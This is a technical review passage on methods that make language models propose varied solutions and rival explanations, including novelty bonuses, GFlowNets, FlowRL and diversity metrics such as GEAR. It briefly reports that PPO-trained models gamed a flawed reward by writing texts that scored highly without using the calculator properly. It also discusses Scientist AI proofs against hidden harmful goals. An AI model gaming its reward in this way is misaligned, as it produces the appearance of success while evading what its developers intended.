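The methods differ in what a wrong answer can earn. Take a batch of four answers. Two are correct and use the usual method, one is correct and unusual, and one is wrong and very odd. The table shows the reward under three rules, with the advantage (reward minus batch average) in brackets:

| Answer | Novelty | Correctness + 2 × novelty | Correctness × novelty | Bonus added only if correct |
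|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, correct | 0.1 | 1.2 (−0.4) | 0.1 (−0.1) | 1.2 (+0.05) |
| Usual, correct | 0.1 | 1.2 (−0.4) | 0.1 (−0.1) | 1.2 (+0.05) |
| Unusual, correct | 0.6 | 2.2 (+0.6) | 0.6 (+0.4) | 2.2 (+1.05) |
| Odd, wrong | 0.9 | 1.8 (+0.2) | 0 (−0.2) | 0 (−1.15) |

Under the first rule, training makes the unusual wrong answer more likely and the usual correct answer less likely. If the bonus's weight were below 1.25 instead of 2, the usual correct answers would still receive more reward than the wrong one. Multiplying keeps wrong answers from outscoring correct ones at any weight, but a correct answer that closely resembles the others then receives almost as little reward as a wrong one.

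On open-ended requests, where a second model scores quality, Li and colleagues found little difference between adding the quality and diversity scores and multiplying them. The models gave 5.2 distinct answers per prompt with addition and 5.5 with multiplication, compared with 2.1 under GRPO. Li and colleagues preferred multiplication mainly because it has no weight to tune.

*ExTra*, by Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), uses the third rule, with novelty measured against other answers in the batch and recent correct solutions to the same problem. It also adds the bonus later than usual, after GRPO has divided by the batch's standard deviation:

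advantage = GRPO advantage + γ · novelty, if the answer is correct.

Whether the bonus is added before or after dividing by the standard deviation matters most when all the answers in a batch are right or all are wrong. Suppose four wrong answers get bonuses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, added before the division. The standard deviation is only 0.043, so the last answer gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as the only correct answer in a batch of four would get without any bonus. Making the bonuses ten times smaller would not change this advantage, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. If the bonuses are added after the division, the developer can control their size.

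It may help to give wrong answers a bonus too. When every answer to a problem is wrong, a bonus restricted to correct answers is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The bonuses of Tuyls and Song still push the model to try something else. Hu and colleagues handle such problems separately, by restarting the model from a promising point in a failed solution.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. Compared with GRPO, the novelty bonus alone raised average pass@1 from 47.1% to 51.1% and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. Restarts alone lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points, but the two together raised it to 73.2%. A bonus for correct answers can still be too large. When they raised γ, which controls the size of the bonus, from 1 to 5, pass@1 fell to 41.6% and pass@16 to 60.9%, both well below GRPO.

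| Method | What counts as different | Compared with | Can a wrong answer earn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING | Kind of solution | Current batch | No |
| Hidden-state bonus | Direction of the hidden states | Current batch | Yes |
| Count bonus | Final answer | All earlier answers to the problem | Yes |
| Frozen-reference bonus | Surprising tokens | Model before reward training | No |
| ExTra | Meaning of the text | Batch and recent correct solutions | No |

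Maniparambil and colleagues argue for a fixed standard because a moving one drifts as the model learns and weakens the signal. But if a model adopts one method that scores as surprising against the frozen copy and uses it every time, that method will keep scoring as surprising. Comparing solutions within a batch limits this problem, since identical solutions all get the same score, but it doesn't reward the model for going back to the old method. Under DARLING, either method would get a higher reward whenever it became the rarer of the two. The count bonus has the opposite weakness, since a model could maximise it, as Song and colleagues note, by filling a batch with copies of whichever answer it had given least often.

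### Counting kinds of correct answer

Pass@k is only an indirect measure of variety, because it can rise even when a model loses some of its correct methods. Suppose one model is correct 30% of the time, with its correct answers spread evenly over three methods, and another is correct 90% of the time, always by the same method. The second model has the higher pass@8, almost 100% against 94%.

d'Aliberti and colleagues separate accuracy from variety with ModeBench, their benchmark of problems with many correct solutions. The program that checks an answer also identifies its kind. If q is the share of correct answers that belong to a given kind, the chance that two correct answers differ in kind is

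diversity = 1 − Σ q².

An even split between two kinds scores 0.5, a 90:10 split scores 0.18, and a single kind scores 0.

By this measure, the most accurate models are among the least varied. On the first three levels of difficulty, seven leading models from 2026 answered 99.1% of questions correctly, with an average diversity of 0.23. One model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a diversity of 0.57 but answered only 27% of its questions correctly. On a set of graph-colouring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight answers per problem, 1,024 in all. Every answer was valid, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average.

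The study also compared several other ways of encouraging variety during reward training, though not the bonuses described above. The gains from each of these methods were mostly limited to one type of task. One method nearly tripled the effective number of kinds on the task of choosing ingredients under constraints, but did little for diversity on other tasks.

Re:Max, the remedy that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose, stores one example of each new kind of correct solution that a model finds to a training problem. It then trains the model to reproduce all the stored examples equally, in addition to ordinary reward training. It gives no bonus for rarity, but a kind of solution that the model found once gets as much practice as one it found a thousand times. The stored set resembles a quality-diversity archive with a cell for each kind of solution, except that later examples never replace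 the first, because all correct solutions score the same.

For a model with half a billion parameters, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% relative to standard training and nearly doubled the effective number of kinds of solution. This was partly due to equal practice, because when the researchers instead replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, the model lost about 0.6 kinds per graph-colouring problem. The method can store only solutions that the model finds, so it is better at preserving variety than at creating it.

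### Averaging two versions of a model

Dang and colleagues recovered lost pass@k with weight ensembling, which averages the parameters of an early and a late version of a model. If a parameter is 0.2 in the early version and 0.6 in the late one, the new model uses 0.4. The method needs no bonus, classifier or list of kinds. Pass@1 also improved, so the new model was not simply a compromise between a varied model and an accurate one.

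Averaging takes much less computing time than the bonuses. It is done once, after training, whereas ExTra's restarts and novelty measure added more than five minutes to each training step. But averaging gives developers less control, because it restores whatever variety the early version had, whereas they can choose what DARLING's classifier treats as different. It is also unlikely to help with a kind of solution that neither version produces. And the loss of variety that Dang and colleagues repaired came from fine-tuning on example solutions, so their result doesn't show that averaging would work as well as a bonus against narrowing caused by rewards.

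Combining separate models is another option. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that mixing answers from two independent models covered more kinds of solution than either model alone, because different models concentrate on different solutions.

### Several derivations are not several rivals

A student can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them one at a time, by pairing 1 with 100 and 2 with 99 and so on, or by using a formula. All three methods give 5,050, and no observation could support one over another. Most of the bonuses above reward this kind of variety. It helps on a hard problem, where one method may succeed after another fails, but it doesn't supply rival hypotheses.

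With the machine that returned 1 for inputs of 1, 10 and 100, for example, a model could reach "always 1" by noticing that the outputs never change, by testing and rejecting other rules, or by arguing from simplicity. DARLING's mathematics classifier might treat these as three kinds of solution, and the frozen-reference bonus could reward whichever argument was least expected. Neither guarantees a reward for proposing digit reversal, which also fits the three outputs but gives 21 for an input of 12. Pass@k wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a model that proposes "always 1" every time is always correct and scores 100% for every k.

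Song's count bonus is closer to what a search for explanations needs, because it compares final answers and ignores the route. If the final answer were the rule itself, "always 1" would soon earn almost nothing extra and digit reversal would earn the full bonus. The bonus would have to be limited to correct rules, or "always 2" would earn it in full too. The published results don't show how well this would work, because each mathematics problem had only one right answer. On unsolved problems, a batch of eight contained 5.4 different answers with the penalty for copies, up from 4.8 with GRPO, but the additional answers were wrong. On solved problems, it contained 2.3 with either method.

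ModeBench includes both kinds of variety. In its arithmetic and algebra tasks, solutions use different methods to reach the same answer. In graph colouring and ingredient selection, the answers themselves differ, which is closer to an admissible set. But two valid colourings don't contradict each other, whereas "always 1" and digit reversal can't both be right about 12.

One of the study's tests more closely resembles the situation of a scientist whose favoured hypothesis has failed. The researchers collected eight answers from a model, then removed a colour or an ingredient from the problem and checked whether any of the eight still worked. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left, and when they had none, they found a new one in fewer attempts.

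## Sampling explanations in proportion to their reward

A diversity bonus makes rare answers more attractive, but it usually leaves open what mixture of answers the model should end up with. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, start from the mixture. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, replaced the goal of finding the highest reward with the goal of proposing each candidate x with probability

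π(x) = R(x) / Z,

where R(x) is its reward, which must be positive, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all candidates.

For the number machine, suppose "always 1" and "reverse the digits" each earn 1, while "divide the number by itself" earns 0.5 because it gives no result for 0. Then Z is 2.5, and the three rules should make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the proposals. This mixture averages a reward of 0.9. A policy that proposes only "always 1" averages 1, so ordinary reward training would favor it.

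Inverse probability scaling also aims to sample explanations in proportion to their reward, but it has to estimate the proportions from a batch. A GFlowNet builds each candidate in steps and computes the probability of every step.

### Flow through the steps

With only three candidates, a program could list them and draw from the list. When there are too many to list, the model has to choose its first step without seeing where each option leads, even though the right choice depends on the total reward of the candidates each option can lead to. Bengio and colleagues picture this total as a flow, like water that enters at the start, divides at each choice and leaves at the finished candidates, with R(x) leaving at x.

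Suppose a causal graph can contain two arrows, A → B and C → D, each present or absent. That makes four graphs. If each has a reward of 1, the flow is:

| Graph so far | Flow in | Flow that stops here | Flow that continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 4 | 1 | 1.5 to each one-arrow graph |
| Only A → B | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only C → D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both arrows | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The policy takes each action with probability proportional to its flow. From the empty graph, it stops with probability 1/4 and adds each arrow with probability 3/8. From a one-arrow graph, it stops with probability 2/3 and adds the other arrow with probability 1/3. The chance of ending with both arrows is therefore 2 × 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4, which matches the target probability. Bengio and colleagues proved that whenever the flow into every unfinished candidate equals the flow out, the policy produces each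 finished candidate x with probability R(x)/Z.

Two routes lead to the graph with both arrows, because either arrow can be added first. A method that treats each route as a separate candidate would count five routes and give this graph 40% of the samples instead of 25%. The error grows quickly with the number of arrows, since ten arrows can be added in 3,628,800 orders. Reward training has a similar bias, as in the grid where the policy stopped going to an end point with 7 paths and went to an equally good one with 35 instead.

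### Trajectory balance

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, turned this into a loss for one complete route τ that ends at candidate x:

loss(τ) = ( log [Z · P_F(τ)] − log [R(x) · P_B(τ)] )².

P_F(τ) is the probability that the policy takes this route, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. P_B(τ) is the backward probability, meaning the probability of this route given that the result is x. The developer can fix it in advance, for example by treating every arrow into a state as equally likely to have been the one taken. Z is a single number learned along with the policy.

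In the example, the route that adds A → B, then C → D, then stops has probability 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8. Multiplying this by Z = 4 gives 1/2. The other side is the reward times P_B, or 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, so the loss is zero. If the network gave this route a probability of 1/4, the two sides would be 1 and 1/2, and the loss would be (log 2)² ≈ 0.48. Training would lower the route's probability or the estimate of Z.

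If the trajectory balance loss is zero for every complete route, the policy samples in exact proportion to reward. Older losses compared flows one step at a time, so information about the final reward spread slowly back to the early choices. In tests on grids, molecules and sequences, Whitammer and colleagues found that policies learned faster with trajectory balance.

A language model writes each text in only one order, so P_B is 1 and the loss for a text y simplifies to

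loss(y) = (log Z + log π(y) − log R(y))².

### Molecules with many different cores

The standard way to sample in proportion to a score is Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC. It makes small random changes to a candidate and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that gives the right proportions in the long run. This can take a very long time if good candidates lie far apart, because the chain has to cross a region of poor ones to get from one to another.

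Bengio and colleagues first compared the methods on a four-dimensional grid with eight positions per side and 16 separate regions of high reward near its corners. They lowered the reward between these regions from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001. As this reward fell, MCMC took much longer to visit every region, while the GFlowNet barely slowed down. PPO found all 16 regions only with an unusually strong entropy bonus, and took longer than the GFlowNet.

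In the main experiment, each method built molecules from ready-made blocks, with up to 10¹⁶ possible states. A separate neural network supplied the reward by predicting how strongly a molecule would bind to a protein, with most rewards between 0 and 10. The researchers then measured the average similarity among each method's 1,000 best molecules, using a measure that gives identical molecules a score of 1. The average was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.62 for PPO and 0.59 for MARS, an MCMC method.

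They also counted core structures, which ignore the side groups attached to a molecule's rings. Among molecules with a predicted score above 8, the GFlowNet found more than 1,500 different cores and MARS fewer than 100. Counting cores is a stricter test than counting different molecules, because small variations on one core count only once.

Variety also helped when the reward was uncertain. In a simulation of repeated experiments, each method proposed 200 molecules per round, a docking program scored them, and the network that supplied the reward was retrained on those scores. The GFlowNet's molecules were more varied than those from MARS and scored consistently better. All of these scores were computer predictions, so they do not show that the molecules would work as drugs.

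### When the reward is a posterior

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation after seeing the observations:

posterior = prior × likelihood / probability of the observations.

In Bayes' rule, the prior is how plausible an explanation was beforehand, and the likelihood is the probability it gives to what happened. The denominator is the same for every explanation. If the reward is prior × likelihood, Z equals that denominator, and a GFlowNet that has learned its target samples each explanation with its posterior probability. This doesn't require calculating Z, which would mean summing over every possible explanation.

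*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) applies this to causal graphs. The network starts with a graph that has no arrows and adds one at a time, and the program blocks any arrow that would create a loop. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, calls the method an ideal fit for the problem because a graph divides naturally into arrows.

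With five variables there are only 29,281 graphs, few enough to calculate the exact posterior. Deleu and colleagues did this for 20 artificial datasets of 100 observations each. They found that the exact probability of each arrow, and of each longer causal path, closely matched its frequency in the GFlowNet's samples. Unlike HypoSpace's recovery score, this comparison tests whether the model proposes each explanation in proportion to its posterior probability.

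Real data on 11 signalling proteins in immune cells gave a less clear result. The researchers counted how many arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to turn each sampled graph into a published graph with 17 arrows. The GFlowNet's graphs needed 22.9 changes on average, while those from a rival method, BCD Nets, needed only 18.1. But 1,000 samples from BCD Nets contained just two different graphs, both with few arrows. A graph with no arrows would need only 17 changes, so this measure can favour a sampler that has collapsed onto graphs with few arrows.

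The GFlowNet's samples covered many graphs with high scores, including sets of graphs that are indistinguishable given the observations. But none of the methods did much better than guessing at which arrows are in the published graph, scoring between 0.48 and 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Deleu and colleagues added data from experiments that disturbed particular proteins, the GFlowNet reached 0.70 and an MCMC method 0.67. The exact posterior reaches 0.82, so the GFlowNet had missed some of the information in the data.

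More data can make training harder, because adding one arrow may then greatly increase a graph's reward or reduce it almost to zero, and the network has trouble fitting such large changes. Shrinking these changes would make training easier, but the samples would no longer follow the posterior.

### Language models and hidden reasons

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, began with a test much like the 1-or-2 task. They asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for a random whole number between 0 and 100. After PPO training, the model gave valid numbers, but some remained far more common than others. GFlowNet training made the distribution almost perfectly even, and its KL divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001. They note that simple imitation would also have worked here, because anyone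 can produce examples of random numbers. Imitation is harder to use for explaining a new set of observations, because nobody can easily produce fair samples of the explanations.

For harder tasks, they treated the reasoning between a question and its answer as something to infer. In one example, a cat was hungry and is now sleepy and no longer hungry, and a plausible link is that it ate a mouse. The reward for a link is the probability that the original language model gives to the whole text with the link included. Sampling links in proportion to this reward means sampling from the model's posterior over what happened in between.

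They tested this on five-sentence stories with the fourth sentence missing. The GFlowNet's sentences were closer to the originals than those from a model trained to imitate examples, and GPT-4 rated them 3.4, compared with 2.7 for the other model's. These scores show that the GFlowNet's sentences made sense of the ending, but they don't measure how many different explanations it could offer.

The largest gains came in arithmetic with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. The models trained on problems with three or four numbers:

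| Training | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO had produced texts that earned a high reward without using the calculator properly. Hu, Jain and colleagues argue that a GFlowNet is less vulnerable to such a flawed reward because it doesn't concentrate on one kind of high-scoring text. But each sum has one correct answer, so the texts vary in method rather than explanation.

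### A thousand poor explanations

GFlowNets share a weakness with inverse probability scaling, since many poor explanations can together outweigh a few good ones. If two explanations earn 1 and a thousand others earn 0.01, the good pair gets only 17% of the samples. A common remedy is to raise every reward to a power:

| Power | Share of the good pair | How much more often a reward of 1 appears than 0.9 |
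|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 95% | 1.2 times |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 1.5 times |
| 100 | almost 100% | about 38,000 times |

In one test on molecules, Bengio and colleagues raised the reward to the power of 4, and the samples moved towards higher rewards as expected. A very high power concentrates the samples on the highest rewards even when the differences are tiny, as a weak KL penalty does, for the same mathematical reason.

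Raising rewards to a power is a matter of preference when the reward is a rough score for molecules. It is harder to justify when the reward is a posterior, because squaring a posterior counts the prior and every observation twice. If each of the thousand weak explanations has 1% of the posterior weight of each leading one, there is an 83% chance that the truth lies among the weak ones, so a sampler that draws 83% of its proposals from them represents the uncertainty correctly.

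The dilution may also do little harm to someone who only wants a list of the leading rival explanations. The two good explanations still make up 8% of the samples each, so 100 draws will almost certainly include both, and sorting by reward will bring them to the top. With a million weak explanations instead of a thousand, each good one would appear about once in 10,000 draws, so 100 draws would probably include neither and sorting them would not help.

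Trajectory balance takes the logarithm of the reward, so explanations that don't fit can't have a reward of exactly zero. Developers can give them a tiny positive reward instead, but these rewards add up when there are many wrong explanations. If a billion wrong rules each had a reward of one in a million, their total would be 1,000. Three good rules with a reward of 1 each would total only 3, so the sampler would almost always draw a wrong rule.

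A sampler can also concentrate for good reasons. Suppose a prior halves the plausibility of a rule for every extra bit needed to write it down, and that "always 1" takes 5 bits, division 8 and digit reversal 10. All three fit the observations perfectly, so only the prior separates them:

| Rule | Prior weight | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1/32 | 86% |
| Divide the number by itself | 1/256 | 11% |
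| Reverse the digits | 1/1,024 | 3% |

Digit reversal is rare here because someone chose a prior that favours short rules. If it took 25 bits to encode, it would be about a million times rarer than "always 1", and even a perfect sampler would seem to have collapsed. Unlike most language models, the sampler can be checked directly, because a program can calculate the rewards of any two explanations and their frequencies should have the same ratio. If a person thinks of a rival explanation with a high reward that the sampler almost never proposes, the training has failed.

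### Explanations that training never visits

Trajectory balance guarantees sampling in proportion to reward when the loss is zero on every complete route, but training can check only the routes it tries. Suppose, as before, that "always 1" and digit reversal each have a reward of 1 and division has a reward of 0.5. If training never tries digit reversal, the model can settle on 67% for "always 1" and 33% for division, with Z at 1.5. The loss is then zero on every route tried, so it can't be used to detect that digit reversal is missing, even though that rule has the same reward as "always 1".

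A network may give some probability to an untried candidate because the candidate resembles good ones the network has tried. This helps with molecules that share parts, but is less likely to help with an explanation built on a different principle from theirs.

GFlowNets have an advantage over most reward training here because they can learn from candidates that another policy proposed. Bengio and colleagues took a random step 5% of the time. Hu, Jain and colleagues sampled some texts at a higher temperature and stored past texts to train on again. For arithmetic, they also started the store with 50 worked examples. Once a rare explanation is in the store, training can return to it even if the current policy would hardly ever produce it. The explanation must first be found, though, and Hu, Jain and colleagues list exploration as unsolved. An archive from novelty search or MAP-Elites could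 in principle supply the missing candidates.

### FlowRL and the choice of divergence

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted trajectory balance to reasoning models that write thousands of tokens per answer. Their target is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(β · r̂(y)),

where r̂ is the advantage that GRPO would calculate. They set β to 15. (A larger β here means more concentration, the reverse of its role in a KL penalty.) They also divide the log-probabilities by the length of the answer, so that long answers don't produce enormous updates, and correct for answers that came from a slightly older version of the policy.

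They compared FlowRL with PPO and GRPO on six sets of mathematics problems and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The figures are average accuracy:

| Training | Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | Mathematics, 32 billion | LiveCodeBench, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% |

GPT-4o-mini also rated how varied the solutions were to problems from two mathematics competitions, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the next best. The solutions varied in their methods, as they did with most of the diversity bonuses.

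Apart from its adjustment for length, FlowRL's target has the same form as the best policy in ordinary training with a KL penalty, so two correct answers of equal length keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. This may be why FlowRL recovered fewer explanations than GRPO on two of the three kinds of HypoSpace puzzle when Sinha and colleagues tested both.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* argues instead that FlowRL still favours a few modes because it minimises the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the target. Suppose two explanations deserve half the probability each and a policy proposes only one. The reverse divergence is then log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the forward divergence is infinite. Zhu and colleagues chose the reverse divergence because they can sample from the policy but not from the target. GX-Chen and colleagues' objection that the direction matters only when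 training falls short of the target applies here too.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes an alternative, DMPO, which sets a target distribution over only the sampled batch of answers. Each answer's target share is proportional to exp(reward/α). With α = 1, in a batch of three correct answers and one wrong one, each correct answer should get about 30% and the wrong one about 11%. DMPO compares these targets with the policy's relative probabilities for the same four answers, adjusted for length, and adds the squared differences to the usual GRPO loss. The target doesn't depend on the reference model, so correct answers get equal shares regardless of how likely they are under that model.

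The main test used optimisation puzzles presented as images, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The quality ratio measures how close a solution comes in quality to one from a specialised solver, and invalid solutions count as zero. The mathematics column shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Training | Quality ratio | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.4% | 42.5% |
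| FlowRL | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| DMPO | 43.1% | 44.5% |

FlowRL did worse than GRPO in mathematics here, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found, though the two studies used different starting models and training problems. DMPO's advantage is weak evidence of variety, because neither column counts different solutions. Training on the matching term alone gave a quality ratio of 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO, so the gain depended on combining the two. Since the target covers only the answers in the batch, DMPO can't give a share to an explanation the model didn't sample.

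### Scientist AI

The most ambitious use of explanations as posterior samples is the Scientist AI, which is still a proposal. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the original GFlowNet work, and colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would have no goals of its own. Its world model would generate causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability, with a prior that falls exponentially with a theory's length. A second part would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions.

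The argument for averaging over theories is about safety. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but an action has a 90% chance of causing serious harm under one and no chance under the other. The average is 45%, which is a good reason not to act. A system that had settled on one theory would report either 90% or 0%, depending on which theory it found. Standard training objectives don't penalise settling on one theory in this way.

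The proposal suggests GFlowNets as one way to train such a system and cites the work on causal graphs as evidence that this can work. It also notes that researchers have tried these methods only on theories from particular fields that are short enough for a small network to generate, and that it is still an open question which language theories should be written in. The language determines which theories count as short, and therefore which ones the prior favours.

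Later work has developed the theory but not yet the system. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add an "Explainer", which proposes statements that might account for the facts behind a question. A second network, the Predictor, estimates each statement's probability and averages over the statements. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals. They give requirements but no finished algorithm for the step that separates facts about the world from things people have merely claimed. *AI Safety* (September 2026) also describes Scientist AI as a set of design requirements.

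The proof covers hidden goals but not honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which could include missing a rival theory. If the Explainer never proposed the theory that predicts harm, the average would be as overconfident as an answer based on a single theory.

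## Training models to propose explanations that predict different things

GFlowNets and diversity bonuses both need a rule for when two explanations count as different. If the rule compares wording, a model can satisfy it by rephrasing one idea. Instead of wording, He and colleagues (who devised the puzzle of the machine that returns 1 for 1, 10 and 100) compare the explanations' predictions, and they use the results to train models.

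### When two explanations count as different

Every rule in this table fits the three observations:

| Pair of rules | Wording | Outputs for 12 | Outputs for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always 1" / "The output is constantly 1" | Almost nothing shared | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| "Always 1" / "Reverse the digits" | Nothing shared | 1 and 21 | 1 and 0 |
| "Always 1" / "Divide the number by itself" | Nothing shared | 1 and 1 | 1 and undefined |
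| "Return the first digit" / "Return the largest digit" | One word differs | 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

The simplest measures compare text, for example by counting the word sequences that two explanations share. They rate "always 1" and "the output is constantly 1" as different, though both make the same predictions. The two rules about digits predict different outputs for an input of 12, but these measures rate them as nearly identical.

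*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines embedding distance as 1 − cos(a, b), where a and b are the embeddings of the two texts. The distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. It is probably small for the two phrasings of "always 1", as it should be. But it is probably also small for "first digit" and "largest digit", even though they can predict different things, because the sentences are about the same subject.

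A model can also compare the meanings of two texts directly. It may test whether each text implies the other, or imitate people's judgements of whether the two serve the same purpose, much as DARLING's classifier compares mathematical solutions. To distinguish "always 1" from division, the model would have to detect that the rules differ only at 0.

If the explanations are formal, a program can rewrite each one in a standard form and compare the results, as HypoSpace does with graphs and formulas. This requires no test inputs, but no algorithm can recognise every pair of programs that compute the same thing.

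The remaining option is to run the explanations on the same inputs and compare the outputs. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) count two programs as the same if their outputs match on every test input. Whether two explanations count as different then depends on the inputs, much as a quality-diversity archive depends on its descriptors. On the whole numbers from 0 to 99, "always 1" and digit reversal disagree 98 times, while "always 1" and division disagree only at 0. A random sample of 1,000 whole numbers below a million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including 0.

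Shypula and colleagues accept that their tests can miss such edge cases, because the error only makes a set of programs look less varied than it is. The error is more serious with rival explanations, since the missing input may be exactly the experiment worth doing.

A measure of difference can also reward nonsense if it ignores quality. Shypula and colleagues gave models 108 programming prompts that specified the input format but not the task, so many programs were acceptable. Among three Llama 3.1 models, the base model scored as the most varied by embedding distance, although very few of its programs ran properly. Models trained on human preferences produced a larger number of distinct programs that ran without errors than base models did. Their working programs were less varied, but there were many more of them.

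One of the study's formulas compares programs in pairs and counts a pair as different if one program works and the other fails. Ten working copies of the same program score 0, but, oddly, replacing five of them with programs that fail raises the score to 25/45, or about 56%.

### Consistency, generalizability and two kinds of diversity

GEAR, He and colleagues' scoring method, runs every hypothesis on a shared set S of test inputs. If P_f is the set of input–output pairs that hypothesis f produces on S, the measures are:

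- consistency = share of hypotheses that reproduce every observation
- generalizability of f = |P_f| / |S|
- γ-diversity = number of different input–output pairs across all hypotheses / |S|
- β-diversity = average over pairs of hypotheses of 1 − |P_f ∩ P_g| / |P_f ∪ P_g|

A lookup table that stores the outputs for 1, 10 and 100 but gives no answer for 12 scores lower on generalizability. This score depends only on whether a hypothesis makes a prediction, even if the prediction is wrong. He et al. calculate both kinds of diversity only on consistent hypotheses, and set β to 0 if there are fewer than two of them.

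In the paper's small example, the test inputs are 0, 1 and 2. One hypothesis returns 1, 2 and 3, and the other returns 1, 2 and 2. Both cover every input, so each has a generalizability of 1. Together they produce four different input-output pairs for three inputs, so γ = 4/3. They share two of the four pairs, so β = 1 − 2/4 = 1/2.

The hypotheses disagree on a third of the inputs, but β is 1/2 because each disagreement adds two pairs to the union instead of one. If two hypotheses cover every input and disagree on a fraction d of them, β = 2d/(1 + d).

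With 5 and 12 as test inputs for the number machine, "always 1" and division both return 1 each time, while digit reversal returns 5 and 21, so γ = 2 and β = 2/3. Adding 0 as a test input separates "always 1" from division and raises β to 7/9. γ stays at 2 because division's undefined result doesn't count as a prediction.

γ and β can also disagree about which set is more varied. Suppose four rules give exactly two different answers to every input. γ is 2 however the rules divide, but β is 0.67 if they split two against two and 0.5 if they split three against one. Adding an exact copy of a rule leaves γ unchanged and can lower β. For someone who wants a list of rivals and can delete duplicates, γ is the more useful number.

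### What nine models proposed

He and colleagues tested nine language models on four collections of puzzles whose answers can be written as programs. The puzzles involve objects that switch a machine on or off (ACRE), lists of numbers (List Functions) and small grids (Mini-ARC and ARC-2025). Varying the number of observations from one to four produced 1,500 problems. For each problem, a model wrote one new hypothesis at a time and could see its earlier ones. It stopped after three hypotheses that each either didn't run, contradicted an observation, or shared at least 80% of their predictions with earlier hypotheses.

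The models wrote 50,340 hypotheses, of which 17,835 (35%) were consistent. Another 28,159 contradicted an observation, and 4,346 were not in a usable format. These are averages over the four collections:

| Model | Consistent | γ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 71.7% | 2.27 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 67.1% | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7% | 1.19 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.6% | 1.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.5% | 1.40 | 0.40 |
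| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4% | 1.18 | 0.27 |
| NextCoder-7B | 7.0% | 1.14 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2% | 1.07 | 0.19 |

He and colleagues conclude that size is only weakly linked to diversity among the open models. Llama 3.3 70B does have a lower β than two models a tenth of its size. But Qwen2.5-72B does better than Qwen2.5-7B on both measures, which is the closest to a fair test because they belong to the same family.

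β can also be misleading when few hypotheses are consistent. The ninth model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest β of all, 0.54. That figure comes entirely from ACRE, where fewer than 1% of its hypotheses were consistent. γ has a different bias, since it can only rise as a list gets longer. o1 and o4-mini produced about two to four more consistent hypotheses per problem than the next-best models, so part of their lead reflects longer lists.

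The 80% rule probably removed some real alternatives. If the test inputs were the numbers from 0 to 99 and "always 1" were already on the list, the rule would reject division, because 99 of its 100 results would match. The rule also compares each prediction with those of every hypothesis on the list. If the list contained "always 1" and digit reversal, a model might propose a mixture that returns 1 for even numbers and reverses the digits of odd ones. Each of the mixture's predictions would match one of the two earlier hypotheses, so it would count as a repeat, even though it disagrees with each of them on many inputs. On ACRE, the only outputs are on and off, so once the list contains two hypotheses that disagree on every input, the rule rejects any third.

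### Do more varied hypotheses predict hidden cases?

He and colleagues held back some observations and checked which hypotheses also fitted those. Many failed, but the rest still made different predictions. On ACRE, hypotheses that passed four hidden tests gave an average of about 1.5 different predictions per input. Since only two outputs were possible, their predictions must have differed on about half the inputs.

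The more ambitious claim is that diversity helps to find hypotheses that pass. To test it, He and colleagues started with a set of zero, one or two consistent hypotheses, and scored each possible addition by

score = (generalizability + increase in γ + increase in β) / 3.

They then compared pairs of additions and calculated

ratio = P(higher-scoring one passes) / P(lower-scoring one passes).

This is reported as an odds ratio, but it is a ratio of probabilities. If the higher-scoring hypotheses passed 30% of the time and the lower-scoring ones 20%, the reported ratio would be 1.5, whereas the odds ratio would be about 1.7. The reported ratio was above 1 in most settings and moved towards 1 as the number of hidden cases rose from one to four.

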